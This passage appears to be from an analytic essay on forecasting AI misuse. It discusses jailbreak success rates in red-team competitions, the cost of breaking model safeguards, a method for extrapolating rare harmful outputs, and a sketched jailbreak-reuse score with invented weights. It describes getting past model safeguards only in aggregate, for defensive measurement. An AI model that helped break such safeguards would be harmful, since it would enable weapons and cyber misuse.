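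AI models also change much faster than the flaws that EPSS scores, some of which attackers still try after ten years. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September 2026, and Gray Swan's report on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is dated 17 November, eleven weeks later. A system for predicting misuse that was trained on last year's jailbreaks would rely on data from products that many people had stopped using.

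The clues that identify dangerous attackers are also becoming less reliable. In Anthropic's data, the least skilled attackers used about 16 hacking techniques on average and the most skilled used about 20. The gap is small because AI now does much of the technical work. A state-sponsored spying operation that got the maximum risk score used 30 techniques, similar to the number used by many attackers Anthropic rated medium risk.

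EPSS faces a version of this problem. It relies heavily on published attack code, most of which used to take some skill to write. VulnCheck (2026) found attack code for 10,480 of the flaws catalogued in 2025, and linked much of the growth in such code to AI-generated examples, some of which don't work. EPSS will overrate flaws with attack code that doesn't work unless its builders train it to recognize such code, which may be one reason they improved their code classifier for version 5.

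EPSS predicts attackers' behavior fairly well even though attackers adapt. It can do this because there are many of them and most reuse tools that already work, so one gang's change of plan barely affects the total. The terrorist in Brown and Cox's example, by contrast, makes one choice. Brown and Cox also claimed, citing a 2005 book, that experts predict such opponents slightly less well than random guessing. The geopolitical tournament that Friedman and colleagues later analysed is evidence against such a sweeping claim, since its best forecasters were usually right when they were confident. Adaptation is therefore a weak objection to forecasting next month's ordinary criminal misuse, but a strong one to forecasting a single operation by a foreign intelligence agency, where hedging makes more sense than relying on one probability.

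### When a warning prevents the harm

Suppose a score gives each of 50 jailbreaks a 40% chance of misuse, and the developer responds by blocking all 50 within a day. Attackers misuse two. The observed rate is 4%, so the score looks ten times too high, even if attackers would have misused 20 of the jailbreaks had the developer done nothing. If the score's builders train the next version on that record, it will score similar jailbreaks too low, the developer will take longer to block them, and misuse will rise.

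Attackers may also react to the score. Brown and Cox imagine a terrorist who sees the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The terrorist picks the middle one, because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work. The attacks ranked most likely then never happen. A less confident terrorist might choose whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would correctly predict the attack.

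EPSS counts exploitation attempts even against patched machines, so one company's patching hardly changes the outcome it predicts. An AI developer, by contrast, can block a jailbreak for every user of its service at once.

Part of the remedy is to copy the EPSS label by counting attempts to use a jailbreak even after the developer has blocked it. Some attackers will keep trying a blocked technique, though many will give up. Developers should also record the date of each fix so that analysts can compare misuse per day of exposure, as they would have to when testing CJS levels. A developer with a backlog of minor jailbreaks could fix them in random order to measure how much difference a quick fix makes, but leaving a dangerous jailbreak open for an experiment would be indefensible.

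To stop attackers from using the scores, the developer could keep each one secret until the fix is in place and then publish it with the result. Outsiders could still check the calibration, though only later.

### Few attacks on AI-found flaws

VulnCheck's figures show why it is useful to estimate how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Garrity, of VulnCheck, found 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous six months, while the number newly exploited grew by only 10%.

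Attackers had exploited much the same share of the flaws that researchers found with AI, 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, in which it uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's software. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. Flaws often go unexploited even when working attack code exists. In 2025, VulnCheck added about 420 of that year's flaws to its list of exploited ones, compared with the 10,480 for which it had found some attack code.

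A model can therefore get far better at finding flaws without an immediate jump in attacks, and a capability tier would reflect only the improvement. But the figures leave out a lot.

Garrity's figures are early. The median exploited flaw reached VulnCheck's list 80 days after publication, so attackers have had little time to use many of the flaws from the first half of the year. Garrity's ratio implies that about 35,000 flaws were published between January and June. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, so roughly two thirds of those flaws appeared after the period Garrity studied.

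The match between 1.3% and 1.4% is also less informative than it looks. The 1.4% compares newly exploited flaws of any age with newly published ones, while the 1.3% follows one group, the AI-found flaws. About 200 flaws, or 0.6% of the half-year's total, were attacked within 31 days of publication. Compared with that rate, the AI-found flaws look somewhat riskier than average. Neither comparison is exact, and with only 14 cases, the rate for AI-found flaws could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

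Most importantly, the list covers flaws that defenders found with AI. Poireault (2026) explains in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the flaws came from Garrity's tracking of Glasswing and from a research initiative at Berkeley. People in such projects report flaws so that someone can fix them. Criminals who find flaws with AI keep quiet about them, and the AI count would not include criminals' use of AI to exploit flaws that humans found.

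Other counts look more worrying. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more in 2025, up from 71. Both companies can be right, because the share of flaws that attackers exploit can fall while the number of serious flaws they exploit rises.

None of these counts measures damage, and likelihood alone can mislead. Suppose one jailbreak has a 30% chance of misuse and would cause $20,000 in damage, while another has a 0.5% chance and would cause $100 million. Expected damage is $6,000 for the first and $500,000 for the second, but a developer that ranked them by likelihood would start with the first.

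EPSS can leave out damage because its users know which of their machines matter. A forecaster of AI misuse could do something similar by giving separate probabilities for losses above, say, $1 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Losses above $1 million might be frequent enough for forecasters to check that probability within a few years. The probability for $1 billion would rest on judgement for much longer, as the forecasts of epidemics do.

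### Events that happen often enough to count

Safeguard failures are much more common than attacks. Gray Swan measures how often a jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, and has results for 54 models. GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of chemical attempts and 2.9% of biological ones. Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed in 5.7% of chemical attempts and 6.2% of biological ones.

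The company also runs public competitions with prizes. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models over twelve days, and 157,308 of the attempts (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These rates are less precise than they look given the many attempts, because only 1,179 people succeeded, with an average of 133 successes each. People who find a trick that works will use it again, so the results depend on what about a thousand people discovered, and a few additional talented participants could change a model's position. A developer could still forecast its next model's break rate before a competition like this and find out within weeks whether the forecast was right.

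A capability tier is a poor substitute for such tests. Davies found that models' scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. The cost of breaking a model's safeguards is another repeatable measure. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but failed to break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3/n rule, even a thousand independent failed attacks would still be compatible with a success rate of 0.3%, which is enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts.

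Some harmful outputs are too rare to show up in a test of practical size. A developer might try 1,000 prompts before release, while users will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives a method for extrapolating from the smaller number to the larger. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still work one time in 10,000. The researchers measure this chance, the elicitation probability, for every test prompt. They then track how the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend the trend.

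Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that Q is 1 in 10,000 for n = 100 and 1 in 1,000 for n = 1,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again and again gives:

| Number of prompts | −log Q | Chance that the worst prompt works |
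|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test. They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little compute. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

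A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer that knew only that 900 ordinary trials had produced no harmful answers would have much less to go on. The method also worked in a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a telltale keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

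This largely solves the problem of too few trials, at least up to the thousandfold extrapolations that Jones and colleagues tested. But they assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts and that attackers would not learn from refusals, so the problem of adaptation remains. Several more steps would also have to follow a harmful answer before it led to harm.

### A sketch of a jailbreak reuse score

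Reuse of a reported jailbreak is closer to real misuse than a competition result is, and it is probably common enough to count. The score sketched here is an illustration with invented numbers.

The event to predict would be an attempt to use a reported jailbreak for a purpose the developer prohibits, within 30 days after the developer confirms the jailbreak. Attempts from accounts belonging to the reporter or the developer's testers would not count. An attempt would count even if a new safeguard blocked it. For cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic already has a suitable list of prohibited uses for Fable 5, which includes writing ransomware, spreading malware and sabotaging power or water systems.

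The developer would produce the label by searching its logs for the technique and having reviewers who had not seen the score judge each match. It would send the clearinghouse only the date and a yes or no. Because a no could mean that the search missed something, the clearinghouse would secretly run test accounts that used known jailbreaks. If the developer found 80% of those tests and reported reuse for 8% of jailbreaks, the true rate would be closer to 10%, or higher if real attackers hide better than the testers.

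The inputs would be facts known on the day of confirmation, saved with their dates as EPSS inputs are. Anthropic's CJS axes already cover several of them. As in the first version of EPSS, the user would add up weights and convert the total to a probability. Here the sum would start from −3.5.

| Fact on the day of confirmation | Weight |
|---|---|
| Somebody has published the technique | 2.0 |
| It works on the first or second try | 0.8 |
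| It works on several developers' models | 0.7 |
| Its output would help an expert attacker | 0.5 |

A published jailbreak that works on the first try, but works on only one model and doesn't help experts, would score −3.5 + 2.0 + 0.8 = −0.7, which gives a probability of 33%. If the technique were still secret, the score would be −2.7 and the probability 6%.

Data on AI misuse may be too scarce to support more than four inputs. The 2019 version of EPSS learned 16 weights from 921 exploited flaws, or about 58 flaws per weight. If attackers reused 60 jailbreaks a year, a model with four inputs would have 15 jailbreaks per input from a year of data.

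To test the score, the clearinghouse would fix the weights using one year's reports and then forecast the next 300 jailbreaks. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Forecast | Jailbreaks | Reused within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 18 |
| 5% | 240 | 12 |

The Brier score would be 0.080, compared with 0.090 for giving every jailbreak the base rate of 10%. A developer that searched its logs first for the 60 high-scoring jailbreaks would catch 60% of the reuse with 20% of the work. But the test would check calibration only loosely. If the true rate in the top group were 30%, chance could produce from about 11 to 25 reused jailbreaks, and a true rate of 20% would produce about 12. The clearinghouse would need several such periods to distinguish a 30% rate from a 20% rate.

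Good results would apply only to jailbreaks that somebody reports and to models that run on a developer's own servers. Attackers who moved to downloadable models would no longer appear in the record, so the score could fall while misuse rose. The score also would not measure damage, so a developer would still want the capability-gain rating beside it.

The clearinghouse should compare the score with forecasts based on CJS level as well as with the base rate. For those forecasts, it could give every jailbreak the past reuse rate for its level. If attackers had reused 15% of past CJS-3 jailbreaks, each new CJS-3 jailbreak would get a 15% chance of reuse. If these forecasts predicted reuse as well as the more complicated score, developers could keep the five levels and publish a reuse rate next to each.
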